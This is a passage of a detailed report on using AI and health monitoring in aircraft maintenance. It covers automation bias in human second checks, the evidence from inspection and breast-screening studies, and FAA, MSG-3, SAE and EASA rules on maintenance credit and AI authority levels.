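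An agent's log can show exactly what the agent wrote and when, but not whether a mechanic did the work. If the agent wrongly marks a valve as replaced, the next search of the aircraft's history will retrieve that entry as evidence. A language model could then summarise the record accurately and still advise the technician to look for the fault elsewhere.

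## Does a human check catch the machine's mistakes?

An engineer who walks out to the aircraft can see that a valve recorded as replaced is still the old one. Supporters of human review also argue that an engineer may know something missing from the data, such as that the aircraft landed hard last week. They add that an engineer may notice that a situation is unfamiliar, and can refuse to release the aircraft.

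People can do all of this, but the check is useful only if they still do it after seeing the machine's answer. Most experiments that test whether they do were run in factories, laboratories and hospitals, so they are only a rough guide to what happens in a hangar.

### What a person can add

*Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* found that people inspected engine blades better when they held them than when they looked at photographs. The practitioners also seemed to use knowledge that the software lacked. They were best at finding tears and nicks and worst at finding dents, an order that reflected both how serious and how visible each kind of damage is. The researchers thought the practitioners might have been searching, perhaps unconsciously, with the consequences in mind, which would be a useful habit in a second check. An instrument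 that can reach the part, such as the study's 3D scanner, can provide some of the same advantage as handling it.

The evidence that people cope better with unfamiliar situations is weaker. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a medical study of people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings, cites this ability as a reason to keep a human in the loop. But in that study, people working with the AI typically did no better than the AI alone at identifying individual awakenings. In aviation, G-REDL's engineers failed to recognise the particle that could have served as a warning.

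Evident, which sells inspection equipment, reports that JetBlue's inspectors have the authority to hold an aircraft on the ground regardless of schedule pressure. The source is a promotional article, which is weak evidence of how often inspectors use that authority. Inspectors also have to notice a problem before they can use it.

### How an all-clear changes what people see

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. A mechanic makes an error of commission by removing a sound valve because the software flagged it as failing. Errors of omission, such as an inspector overlooking a crack because the software did not mark it, are usually more dangerous.

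Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested for errors of omission in a laboratory. They asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Some worked alone. Others received images with the defects already marked, apparently by a robot but actually by the researchers. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five defects had no mark. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Working after the robot roughly doubled the miss rate, from 15% to 34%.

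A supervisor would have had trouble spotting the difference, because both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, spent about the same time searching, and said afterwards that they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues think the students who followed the robot looked at the defects without really taking them in. If so, an airline can't use the time spent or the area covered to tell whether a check is working. The students were not inspectors and the groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

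*Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016), a thesis concerned largely with the nuclear industry, tested an automated aid that detects and measures flaws. Participants agreed with some of the aid's errors and overruled some of its correct answers, which made the measurements of flaw size less reliable overall.

The same thing happened on a larger scale at a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had each worker inspect 200 product images, with a picture of a defect-free product for comparison.

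| Who inspected the products | Defective products found | AI's wrong predictions overruled |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.9% | – |
| Workers who saw the AI's score | 82.0% | 86.4% |
| Workers who saw the score and a heatmap of the suspected defect | 93.0% | 96.9% |

Workers who saw only the score caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they found fewer defective products than the AI did alone. On average, they must have overruled correct warnings on at least 11 of every 100 defective products. The heatmap nearly eliminated this problem, and the workers took about five seconds per image with or without it. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the AI improved on ordinary inspection.

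In a second experiment by Senoner and colleagues, 113 radiologists examined chest X-rays. Here the heatmap did not help people catch errors. Radiologists who had it overruled 50.8% of wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without it. But both groups identified 90.4% of the images with lung lesions, while the AI alone identified 71.4%. The radiologists caught many of the AI's misses, probably because they know that missing a lesion is worse than raising a false alarm.

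Professional experience may offer some protection against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Licensed engineers may therefore be less prone to it than the students were, but real defects are rare, a difficulty that most of these experiments leave out.

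### The better the AI, the rarer the defect

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people doing an artificial baggage-screening task were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of images contained one as when 50% did.

Experts also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test where cancers were common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the test.

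Another mammography study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, compared radiologists' readings of the same images in routine screening and in a test where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists found 61% of the 379 cancers in routine screening and 81% in the test. But the false alarm rate on healthy cases also rose from 2% to 33%, so much of the improvement probably came from radiologists being more ready to suspect cancer.

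AI makes defects even rarer among the parts it passes. Suppose one part in 1,000 has a crack and the software flags 95% of the cracked parts. Out of a million parts, it would pass roughly 999,000, of which 50 would be cracked, or one in 20,000. An inspector who checked 100 of these parts every working day would come across a crack about once in 200 working days. Better software would lengthen that interval and give the inspector even less reason to expect a crack. Having little reason to expect a crack may be why the last inspector of United 232's fan disk missed the one in it.

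### Two checks that miss the same defects

Suppose the AI misses 5% of defects and an inspector working alone misses 10%. If the inspector checks everything independently of the AI, together they miss 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. If the AI's all-clear causes the inspector to miss 60% of the defects the AI missed, together they miss 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%. If the inspector looks only where the AI points, together they miss at least 5%.

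All these figures assume that the inspector accepts every correct warning, which the Siemens workers did not. In general, the combined miss rate is

*m* × *h* + (1 − *m*) × *d*

where *m* is the share of defects the AI misses, *h* is the share of those that the inspector also misses, and *d* is the share of correct warnings that the inspector rejects.

With these numbers, even an inspector who looks only where the AI points would do better on average than one with no AI, but could still miss a dangerous crack. The table also includes a case in which the AI misses half of all cracks, while the inspector alone would still miss 10%.

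| How the inspector works | Defects missed per 10,000 (AI misses 5%) | Cracks missed per 10,000 (AI misses 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Checks everything independently | 50 | 500 |
| Misses 60% of what the AI overlooked | 300 | 3,000 |
| Looks only where the AI points | 500 or more | 5,000 or more |

An inspector influenced by the software's all-clear would miss three times as many cracks as one who had not seen it. The airline could see its overall miss rate fall from 10% to 3% after introducing the software and not realise that its inspectors had become much worse at finding cracks.

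The circuit-board experiment falls between the two middle rows. The robot failed to mark 5 of 96 defects, or 5.2%, and the students who worked after it missed 34% of those. If they accepted every correct mark, the combined miss rate was about 1.8%. It would have been about 0.8% if they had searched as well as the students working alone.

Two checks can also miss the same defects without influencing each other, because some defects are hard for both to detect. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested AI on past mammograms from 1,254 women with breast cancer. The AI gave 26 of the cancers its lowest risk score. Radiologists had also done much worse on these cancers, finding only three of the 26 at screening, compared with 949 of all 1,254. Doctors diagnosed the other 23 between screenings, and some of these may not have been visible earlier.

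Some workplaces are designed so that people look mainly where the AI points. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish kitchen-appliance factory where a robot scans cooker hoods and a person checks the areas it flags. Operators looked at the product 82% less often than before, and checking each hood took 61 seconds instead of 82. The researchers count less looking as a lighter workload, and the operators did report less mental strain. But the study does not report how many defects the operators and the AI missed together.

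### Combined work that succeeded

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. One group had the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI marked suspicious areas and assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists according to risk.

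Radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference could be due to chance. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%.

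This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the radiologists were doing their real job, with cancers as rare as they normally are. The AI also never cleared anyone by itself. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read each mammogram with a low or intermediate risk score, and two read each mammogram with a high score. An airline could copy this by having an inspector examine every panel and using AI to choose which panels need a second inspector.

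AI support had the opposite effect in the test where half the cases had cancer. Detection fell from 81% to 75%, as the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without AI and found only 16 new ones. False alarms also fell, from 33% to 14% of healthy cases. One possible explanation is that the radiologists were unusually suspicious during the test, and the AI's low scores reassured them. In routine screening, where radiologists are less alert, the AI's marks may help more by drawing attention to cancers they would otherwise miss.

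Aircraft inspection is closer to routine screening in this respect, but an airline would find it harder to measure the result. The Swedish researchers could count the cancers that doctors diagnosed in the two years after screening. A missed crack may not be discovered until the next heavy check, or until the part breaks.

### Keeping the second check independent

One remedy is to have the inspector look before seeing the AI's answer. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with simulated mammograms. People who searched each image before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) helps explain why the order matters. On 122 questions where the AI was unsure, seeing its top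 two answers helped people when the AI was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong.

When the inspector examines a part before seeing the AI's result, the AI saves no inspection time but acts as a check on the inspector. This order makes most sense for parts whose failure could destroy the aircraft. *Quantifying Safety-II in aviation maintenance* (Dela Peña, 2026) studied a similar check at an aircraft maintenance organisation, where software reviewed the wording of technicians' electronic log entries and offered advice. Sign-off errors fell immediately when the advice began, and fell further when the software added prompts. This is one of the few results from maintenance itself, but it concerns clear records rather than hidden damage. The published summary does not give the size of the reduction.

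An independent inspection adds a second person to the check. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to find rare letters hidden in noisy images. People working alone found 40% of the letters. Pairs who searched one after the other, without seeing each other's results, found 71%, slightly more than the solo results would predict for two independent searchers.

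In a second experiment, the second person could see marks that appeared to come from the first. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors spent 8.9, but pairs still found 67% of the targets in the part of the test where Cymek could compare them. Seeing the marks therefore did less harm than it had with the circuit boards. It may do more harm in a busy hangar, because second inspectors' effort fell sharply in an earlier experiment where they had other tasks to do at the same time.

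Bertović advises that the second inspector should not know what the first inspector found or who that inspector was. She also criticises the common practice of counting it as a second inspection when a supervisor watches the work or checks the report, because the supervisor never searches the part. In a 1986 survey she cites, 66% of inspectors said they would be unlikely to find something another inspector had missed.

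Planting known defects can make inspectors expect to find something. Airport scanners already insert fake weapons into images of real bags, tell screeners immediately that the weapons were fake, and help identify screeners who need more training. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Adding extra images with a known T and telling students where it was helped them find more of the rare real Ts. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the extra images, so planting only dents would probably do little to help inspectors find cracks.

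Simpler measures have done worse. Becker and colleagues list several that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, including making people wait before answering, recording them on video and showing them which areas they had not looked at. Seeding also has drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets with feedback also increased false alarms. An airline would have to use test pieces or altered images and make sure that nobody confused them with a real aircraft's records.

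Auditors can look for the AI's misses directly by rechecking parts it has passed, but finding enough misses is difficult. If one passed part in 20,000 has a crack, a random audit of 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of including a cracked part, and the auditor might miss the crack. Choosing parts from places where cracks are likely would work better, as would cutting open parts that have reached the end of their service lives.

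These remedies all take time. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The evidence on deadlines is less clear, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) concludes that the influence of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. The Siemens workers needed only a few seconds to check a heatmap against the picture, but an engineer who doubts an all-clear may have to remove a panel and delay a flight.

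### Could inspectors lose the skill to check?

Inspectors could lose the ability to find defects if software does most of the searching, and new inspectors might never acquire it. Some evidence from office work suggests this risk. *Trusting the Tool* reports research on people using language models, which found that fluent help left them confident that they understood the material even though they had learned the least.

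Good results with AI don't settle whether a human check catches the machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomised trials. The Swedish breast-screening trial shows that radiologists detect more cancers with AI, but not how well they would read scans without it after several years of use.

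An airline could easily overlook a loss of skill among its inspectors. If the software missed 5% of damage and an inspector's own miss rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the combined miss rate of the two independent checks would rise only from 0.5% to 1%, still far below the inspector's original 10%. The loss would become obvious only when the software was unavailable or could not detect the type of damage present. Europe's requirement that certifying staff have six months' recent experience would not prevent this, because staff could meet it while relying on AI throughout.

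Regularly testing inspectors without AI on panels with known cracks would show whether they were getting worse. AI might also help people learn. Cymek suggests that trainees could work after a good but imperfect first inspector, because the correct marks would show them what to look for and the missed targets would show that their own search mattered.

### Responsibility without control

Suppose an engineer has ten minutes before departure to sign for an inspection in which software passed 300 images. The engineer can't open most of the images or practically re-inspect the aircraft. If a crack later causes an accident, the signature will identify someone to blame, although it did nothing to prevent the accident. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they can't prevent.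 It argues that to intervene, a person needs to understand that something is wrong and be able to do something about it.

Defenders of the signature can reply that accountability makes people more careful. In the teamwork research that Bertović reviews, people tend to put in more effort when others can identify and evaluate their individual work. In Cymek's second experiment, first inspectors who knew that someone would see their marks spent longer on each image than people working alone, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Having to certify the work personally also gives an engineer a good reason to refuse a manager who wants the aircraft to leave, and American rules already prevent production staff from overruling an inspector.

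Being watched can make people use AI badly. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers did a task with help from an AI that was 85% accurate. When an HR specialist could see how much they relied on it, the share who did better than the AI alone fell from 24.7% to 18.5%. An aircraft engineer might likewise reject a correct warning for fear of looking dependent on software, or accept a wrong all-clear for fear of being blamed for a delay.

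An airline can help engineers catch the AI's mistakes by giving them, before they sign, the original images and measurements, a list of areas the camera did not cover, and enough time to inspect anything doubtful. It can also record how often engineers overrule the AI and what they find when they do. If nobody has overruled an all-clear in a year, the software may be excellent or the engineers may have stopped checking carefully. The airline would need to plant known defects or arrange a separate inspection to find out which.

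## When may monitoring replace a scheduled inspection?

Maintenance credit is regulatory permission to let health monitoring replace or change a required task. If monitoring replaces an inspection, inspectors lose that chance to catch a defect the software missed.

Suppose a scheduled inspection misses 10 of every 100 defects, and a monitoring system that works independently misses 20. If the airline adds the monitoring and keeps the inspection, about two defects in 100 go undetected, four-fifths fewer than with the inspection alone. If the monitoring replaces the inspection, 20 go undetected, which is double the original number.

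Under American rules, an airline needs no authorisation to use monitoring for extra tasks of its own that do not affect airworthiness. The FAA's advisory circular AC 43-218, *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), gives the example of a landing gear brake. The manufacturer's alert comes when 2% of the permitted wear remains, but an airline may choose to remove the brake at 5% to avoid a more expensive repair. However, an airline can relax an alert level on which its approved programme depends only if the FAA has certified the monitoring system for credit.

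### The engine and helicopter precedents

Monitoring began with engines. *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* (Rajamani, 2025) reports that in 1973 the FAA required airlines to monitor the engines of large aircraft for rotor imbalance. Airlines have also long used ground computers for the engine monitoring required for twin-engine aircraft on routes far from a diversion airport. This established that equipment outside the aircraft could help satisfy an airworthiness rule. But the monitoring was an extra condition for flying those routes, so it is a weaker precedent for removing an inspection.

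In 2018 SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, reported that regulators had let several manufacturers use engine monitoring to extend inspection intervals and ease the requirements of airworthiness directives.

In the early 2000s, the FAA issued guidance on credit for vibration monitoring in helicopters. The guidance treated the sensors, the data link and the ground computer as one system. Applicants could use ordinary office computers if they guarded against the computers' errors, for instance by using two different kinds of hardware or independently written software.

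The helicopter guidance excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation*). Operators have used monitoring data to extend the time between overhauls of some transmissions, but the guidance would not have allowed credit for monitoring the planet gears that broke on the two Super Pumas.

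### What an airline must show the FAA

An American airline that wants credit applies for an optional authorisation called D302, which the FAA adds to the airline's operations specifications. The airline must notify its FAA office at least 90 days before it intends to start, which gives the office time to consult the agency's certification specialists. Most of the technical standards come from the design approval holder, usually the aircraft's manufacturer or the company that designed a modification to it.

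| Part of the system | What the airline must show |
|---|---|
| Sensors | The FAA has approved the monitoring system for credit on that fleet |
| Data transmission | Sampling rate, speed and reliability meet the manufacturer's standards |
| Analysis | The ground computers meet the manufacturer's standards for accuracy and integrity |
| Procedures | Who receives an alert, what work it triggers, and who finds out if part of the system stops working |
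| Training | Everyone involved knows which aircraft qualify, which uses count for credit and how to respond to missing data |
| Records | The data are secure and available to the FAA and to accident investigators |

The airline also has to plan for missing data. It should detect any loss as early as possible, either automatically or through a trained technician. If the aircraft stored the readings on board, it can send them later to fill the gap. Otherwise, a technician may have to do the original manual task. G-REDL's operator lacked this kind of safeguard when the aircraft's data card locked up.

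If a monitoring system meets an existing legal requirement, such as engine monitoring on long routes or an airworthiness directive, the FAA automatically classes the function as "critical". The manufacturer then sets transmission and analysis standards to suit that classification, which may include extra security during transmission.

People still make several of the decisions. Anyone who relies on monitoring data alone to judge that a system is in a safe condition must hold a mechanic or repairman certificate. Staff who adjust the maintenance programme may not need a certificate, but they need training. Monitoring can't replace a required independent inspection. The airline may hire the manufacturer or another company to run the monitoring, but the airline remains ultimately responsible.

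The circular is much less specific about validation. It doesn't set a minimum detection rate, a maximum number of false alarms or a size for the trial. Meissner and colleagues complain that the FAA relies on manufacturers to supply the necessary information without specifying how they should demonstrate that a system works. Two of these researchers work for Airbus and Delta, which have a commercial interest in clearer rules, but the circular supports their criticism. The older helicopter guidance requires more of applicants, who must explain the physics behind the monitoring, define how they will validate the method and plan a controlled introduction into service.

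After approval, an airline should feed the monitoring results into the system it already uses to check whether its maintenance is effective. Smaller operators without such a system should report missed defects and false alarms to the manufacturer and the FAA. A missed defect counts if the monitoring system was certified to find that fault and maintenance later confirmed it, which requires someone to examine the part.

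### A third level of analysis in MSG-3

D302 authorises one airline's use of monitoring. The maintenance programme starts with the manufacturer's MSG-3 analysis, which until recently had no general way to substitute monitoring for a task. Analysts classified each failure at Level 1 and chose a task to manage it at Level 2. In 2018 the International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board (IMRBPB), a group of aviation authorities that approves changes to MSG-3, accepted a third level of analysis.

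At Level 3, analysts ask whether monitoring could replace all or part of the task they have just chosen, which MSG-3 calls the classic task. Monitoring that replaces the whole task is an alternative, and monitoring combined with a reduced version of the task is a hybrid. They also consider whether an alert would come early enough for someone to act on it.

The IMRBPB's *Amendment to IP180 to clarify system features to be certified* (2021) restates the main restriction that monitoring may replace only "non-safety tasks". It also may not replace tasks that cover candidate certification maintenance requirements, which may be needed to meet the safety targets in the aircraft's design, like the regular test of a standby pump. Monitoring could therefore replace a scheduled task on the hot-air valve, but not the test of the standby pump.

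The restriction rules out most helicopter uses. According to EASA minutes, by 2023 nobody had used a helicopter monitoring system certified for credit in an MSG-3 analysis. The helicopter industry group had little interest in Level 3, because most of the parts monitored on helicopters fall into the safety categories.

For aircraft structure, MSG-3 already recognises scheduled structural health monitoring, in which attached sensors do the inspection at set intervals. This changes the inspection method but keeps the schedule, so it is a smaller step than letting software decide when an inspection is needed.

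In the 2021 amendment, the IMRBPB also limited the certification requirement to monitoring features on the aircraft. Some participants had understood the original text to require certification of the computers on the ground as well. Airbus and Boeing proposed that the airline's national authority approve the ground part, and Airbus added that the manufacturer need not be involved in developing it. A machine-learning model would often run on the ground, so under Airbus's proposal the specialists who certified the aircraft might never examine it. The FAA's circular gives the manufacturer a larger role, because it expects the manufacturer to set minimum standards for the analysis.

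Regulators still disagree about what kind of maintenance health monitoring is. According to the IMRBPB (2025), EASA's representative at a May 2025 meeting called it "a new animal" that was neither scheduled nor unscheduled. A representative of the United Arab Emirates regulator suggested treating it as a scheduled task with a continuous interval. Under the second view, every hour without data would count as an hour of missed inspection.

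### How much evidence is enough?

SAE International has tried to fill some of the gaps with two recommended practices. *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (ARP5987A, 2024) covers engines. *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (ARP7122, 2025) extends the approach to the whole aircraft. SAE cancelled the engine series in April 2026, so ARP7122 is the current document.

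Both follow the principle that the integrity of the monitoring should match what could happen to the aircraft if the monitoring failed. Integrity means how far people can trust the whole process, from the sensor to the alert on an engineer's screen. An ordinary computer and a single data link might be enough if a wrong reading could only delay a flight, but if it could hide a fault that threatens the aircraft, the applicant would need stronger protection, such as a second data path or separately written software that checks the first result.

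Rajamani, who has helped develop standards in this field for two decades, describes ARP7122 as a checklist of nine questions. The first asks why monitoring is justified. The next six cover the design, the criteria for success and the measures that limit harm if the monitoring fails. The last two cover documentation, maintenance of the monitoring system and continued validation.

SAE International states that the ARP7122 checklist does not answer the question "How much mitigation and evidence are enough?" and leaves the applicant and the regulator to agree on the level of criticality and the protective measures. This flexibility is reasonable, because a brake sensor and a crack detector need different tests. But two regulators could accept very different evidence for the same system, and outsiders may never learn what either accepted.

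Meissner and colleagues also point out that SAE's process includes a comparison between the monitoring and the human inspection it would replace, but does not explain how to measure the monitoring system's performance. Measuring inspectors' performance is also difficult, as the wide differences between inspectors in the FAA's Boeing 737 study showed.

SAE's documents have no authority over MSG-3 by themselves. At the IMRBPB's 2022 meeting, EASA's representative explained that any change to the analysis has to go through the board, and the FAA's representative called integrated health management a "huge philosophical change" in maintenance programmes (IMRBPB, 2022).

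### From 100 hours to 500, and back

In an example from Rajamani, mechanics inspect an engine's magnetic chip detectors every 100 flight hours for metal from worn bearings. The manufacturer then fits a sensor that continuously counts metal particles in the oil, and proposes inspecting the detectors only every 500 hours. This is a hybrid because the inspection remains but happens less often. The text below extends the example into a complete application, and its other figures are hypothetical.

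For an airline with 40 of these engines, each flying 3,000 hours a year, the change would cut inspections from 1,200 a year to 240. Besides saving labour, this would mean 960 fewer occasions a year when a mechanic could leave out a seal, the mistake that nearly brought down Eastern 855.

The analysts first classify the failure that the original inspection is meant to find. Suppose they conclude that the crew would notice a failing bearing and could safely shut down the engine. The inspection is then not a safety task. If they had concluded that the failure could endanger the aircraft, under MSG-3 the application would have ended there.

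They then need to know how well the present inspection works. Suppose a failing bearing sheds metal for 300 hours before it breaks, and each inspection has a 90% chance of finding the metal. Inspecting every 100 hours gives three chances to find it. If the misses are independent, only 0.1% of failing bearings go undetected.

With a 500-hour interval, there is only a 60% chance that an inspection falls within those 300 hours. The inspection therefore catches 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of failing bearings, and the other 46% depend on the particle counter. If the counter misses a share *m* of failing bearings, and its misses are independent of the inspector's, the share that escapes both is

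0.46 × *m*

To match the old figure of 0.1%, *m* can be no more than about 0.22%. By the same arithmetic as for crack detection, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,380 failing bearings with no misses, which is probably more than any manufacturer has.

The answer changes if the old inspection has a blind spot. Suppose that 2% of failing bearings shed metal that never reaches the chip detector, while each inspection still misses 10% overall. All three inspections would then miss slightly more than 2% of failing bearings. The counter could miss about 4.5% and still match the old result, and 66 bearings without a miss would be enough to show this. An applicant can therefore make a new system look acceptable by underestimating how well the old inspection works, so the regulator should ask for evidence about both.

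The manufacturer obtains design approval for the counter and includes the hybrid task in its recommended programme. The airline notifies the FAA at least 90 days ahead and submits its procedures. It also agrees to continue the 100-hour inspections alongside the counter for the first year.

During that year four bearings start to fail, and the counter detects all four. This is encouraging, but with so few cases the airline can be 95% confident only that the counter detects at least 47% of failing bearings. Most of the evidence about detection therefore has to come from the manufacturer's tests and from other airlines. The trial is a much better test of the procedures, including whether data arrive on time and alerts reach someone who acts on them.

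With monitoring, the airline extends its inspection interval from 100 to 500 hours. When an engine's counter passes its threshold, a certificated mechanic removes the chip detector and examines the metal. When the airline borrows an engine without a counter, planners have to put it on the 100-hour schedule. For this reason, the FAA asks airlines with mixed fleets to consider tracking or segregating parts.

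Suppose a fault stops one aircraft from sending data, and the manufacturer allows a gap of 20 flight hours. After that, the engines return to the old 100-hour inspection interval. If a mechanic last inspected them 240 hours ago, they are already 140 hours overdue and must be inspected straight away.

**Returning to the old interval.** Several months later, a mechanic doing a 500-hour inspection finds steel flakes on a chip detector, although the counter on that engine recorded nothing unusual. The airline reports the missed defect to the manufacturer and puts all 40 engines back on 100-hour inspections until someone explains it. The FAA's circular does not specify how many missed defects should end a credit, so the airline and the FAA would have to agree on a limit beforehand.

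If the engines are spread evenly through the 500-hour cycle, 32 of the 40 are already past 100 hours when the old interval returns. An airline that has been doing fewer than five inspections a week then has 32 due at once. If it has reassigned its mechanics or let their training lapse, managers will be under pressure to keep the credit despite the evidence. The airline can withdraw the credit only if it keeps enough people, tools and spare time to return to the old interval.

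The airline also learned from the remaining inspection that the counter had failed. If monitoring had replaced the inspection completely, nobody would have looked at the chip detector, and the first sign might have been an engine failure. A hybrid is therefore a much safer first step than a full alternative, even if it saves less money.

### Has any credit relied on machine learning?

Public records do not show that any regulator has granted maintenance credit to a system that relies on machine learning, although they include several approvals for other or unspecified kinds of monitoring.

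The best-documented cases involve aircraft structure. Meissner and colleagues list approvals or accepted uses of structural monitoring for Wi-Fi antenna installations, fittings in the centre section of the Boeing 737's wing, and the 737's aft pressure bulkhead, the wall at the rear of the pressurised cabin. Rajamani attributes the antenna and bulkhead projects to Delta's maintenance division. The technical details have not been disclosed, so outsiders can't tell how the systems interpret sensor readings. The cases suggest that limiting Level 3 to non-safety tasks does not rule out all monitoring of important structure, because a company can seek separate approval for a particular part.

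Credit through the new MSG-3 process is at an earlier stage. In May 2025 Boeing told the IMRBPB that it already had approved maintenance review board reports that included health monitoring. These reports set out an aircraft type's initial maintenance requirements. Boeing was still introducing the monitoring and thought it was too early to assess how well it worked. Airbus was in a trial phase and expected its first applications by the end of that year. The minutes do not name the parts or analysis methods for either company.

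These approvals seem to conflict with a 2023 paper by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. *Regulatory Aspects for Health Management in Aviation* quotes IATA as writing that regulators, operators and manufacturers "still do not recognize certified credit for health management solutions". Engine makers had reported approvals well before then. IATA probably meant that airlines had no general route to approval, since the earlier approvals were for particular products.

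The IMRBPB has not added rules since then that would make machine learning easier to approve. Its latest paper on health monitoring in EASA's *IMRBPB Issue Papers* dates from May 2023 and covers how to judge whether monitoring is effective. The four papers dated May 2026 are on other topics.

A machine-learning system would have a better chance of earning credit if engineers could give a physical explanation for its alerts. Boeing's engineers knew that a torn seal was causing the 737 MAX valve warnings, and knew which measurements it would affect, so they could explain to a regulator why an alert should work. A model that found an unexplained pattern in thousands of flights might predict failures just as accurately, but its developers would struggle to give the physical explanation that the helicopter guidance calls for. Retraining would also cause difficulty, because a retrained model may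 miss defects that the approved version found, and the FAA expects an airline to analyse changes that could affect its authorisation.

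## What human role do the rules for AI require?

No binding European rule yet sets out what a person must do when AI helps to maintain an aircraft. The general maintenance regulation, No 1321/2014, still requires a person to sign the release, whatever software the organisation has used. The most detailed official account of AI is a guidance document, Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It describes how much authority software might have and works through two examples from maintenance.

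EASA says Issue 02 of the paper is not yet definitive. EASA classes language models as hybrid AI, which Issue 02 does not yet cover. Most of this guidance therefore does not apply to a tool that uses a language model to answer technicians' questions about the manual.

### EASA's scale of authority

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval, and its scale describes how authority is divided between the software and its user. For the slow valve, the levels would look roughly like this:

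| Level | What the software does | The engineer's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Shows that the closing time has risen from five seconds to eight | Full |
| 1B | Suggests replacing the valve tonight or within 20 flights | Full |
| 2A | Opens the work order itself, while the engineer can check and cancel every decision | Full |
| 2B | Shares the planning with the engineer and makes some decisions fairly independently, while the engineer can still intervene in any action | Partial |
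| 3A | Schedules the work alone and alerts the engineer if someone may need to step in | Limited |
| 3B | Schedules the work with nobody involved | None |

The most important step for maintenance is from Level 1 to Level 2. At Level 1, the engineer makes every decision. At Level 2, the software can choose and carry out an action, but the engineer oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3A, the engineer can override the software only after an alert and when safety requires it.

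EASA sets a system's level by its highest capability, even if the airline rarely uses that capability, so an airline can't lower the level by promising to supervise the system closely. EASA tells applicants who are in doubt to choose the higher level.

The levels measure how much authority the AI has, so even a Level 1A display could contribute to a crash if it left out a cracked part and nobody looked elsewhere. EASA deals with danger separately, through an assurance level that rises with the severity of a possible failure. At first it will accept no machine learning at the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B. For unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, it will accept only level D, the least demanding on its list. That could affect many health-monitoring models, which learn what normal flights look like without labelled examples of faults. But EASA did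 not assign an assurance level to either of its maintenance examples, so it is unclear how these limits would apply to a tool used only in the hangar.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0, for software that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or influencing a decision. A program that removes corrupted readings from an archive might qualify, but one that lists the ten worst valves in the fleet would not, because planners use the list to decide which valves to replace.

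### Deciding when to look for corrosion

Airlines now control corrosion with inspections that start at a fixed age and recur at fixed intervals across the fleet. They adjust the intervals from time to time based on how much corrosion inspectors find.

In EASA's corrosion example, a CAMO would use a model to predict how much corrosion was present in particular areas of each aircraft. The model would be trained on the histories of many aircraft, including the temperatures, rainfall, de-icing fluid and pollution each had been exposed to, the cargo it had carried (seafood, for instance) and the corrosion that inspectors had found.

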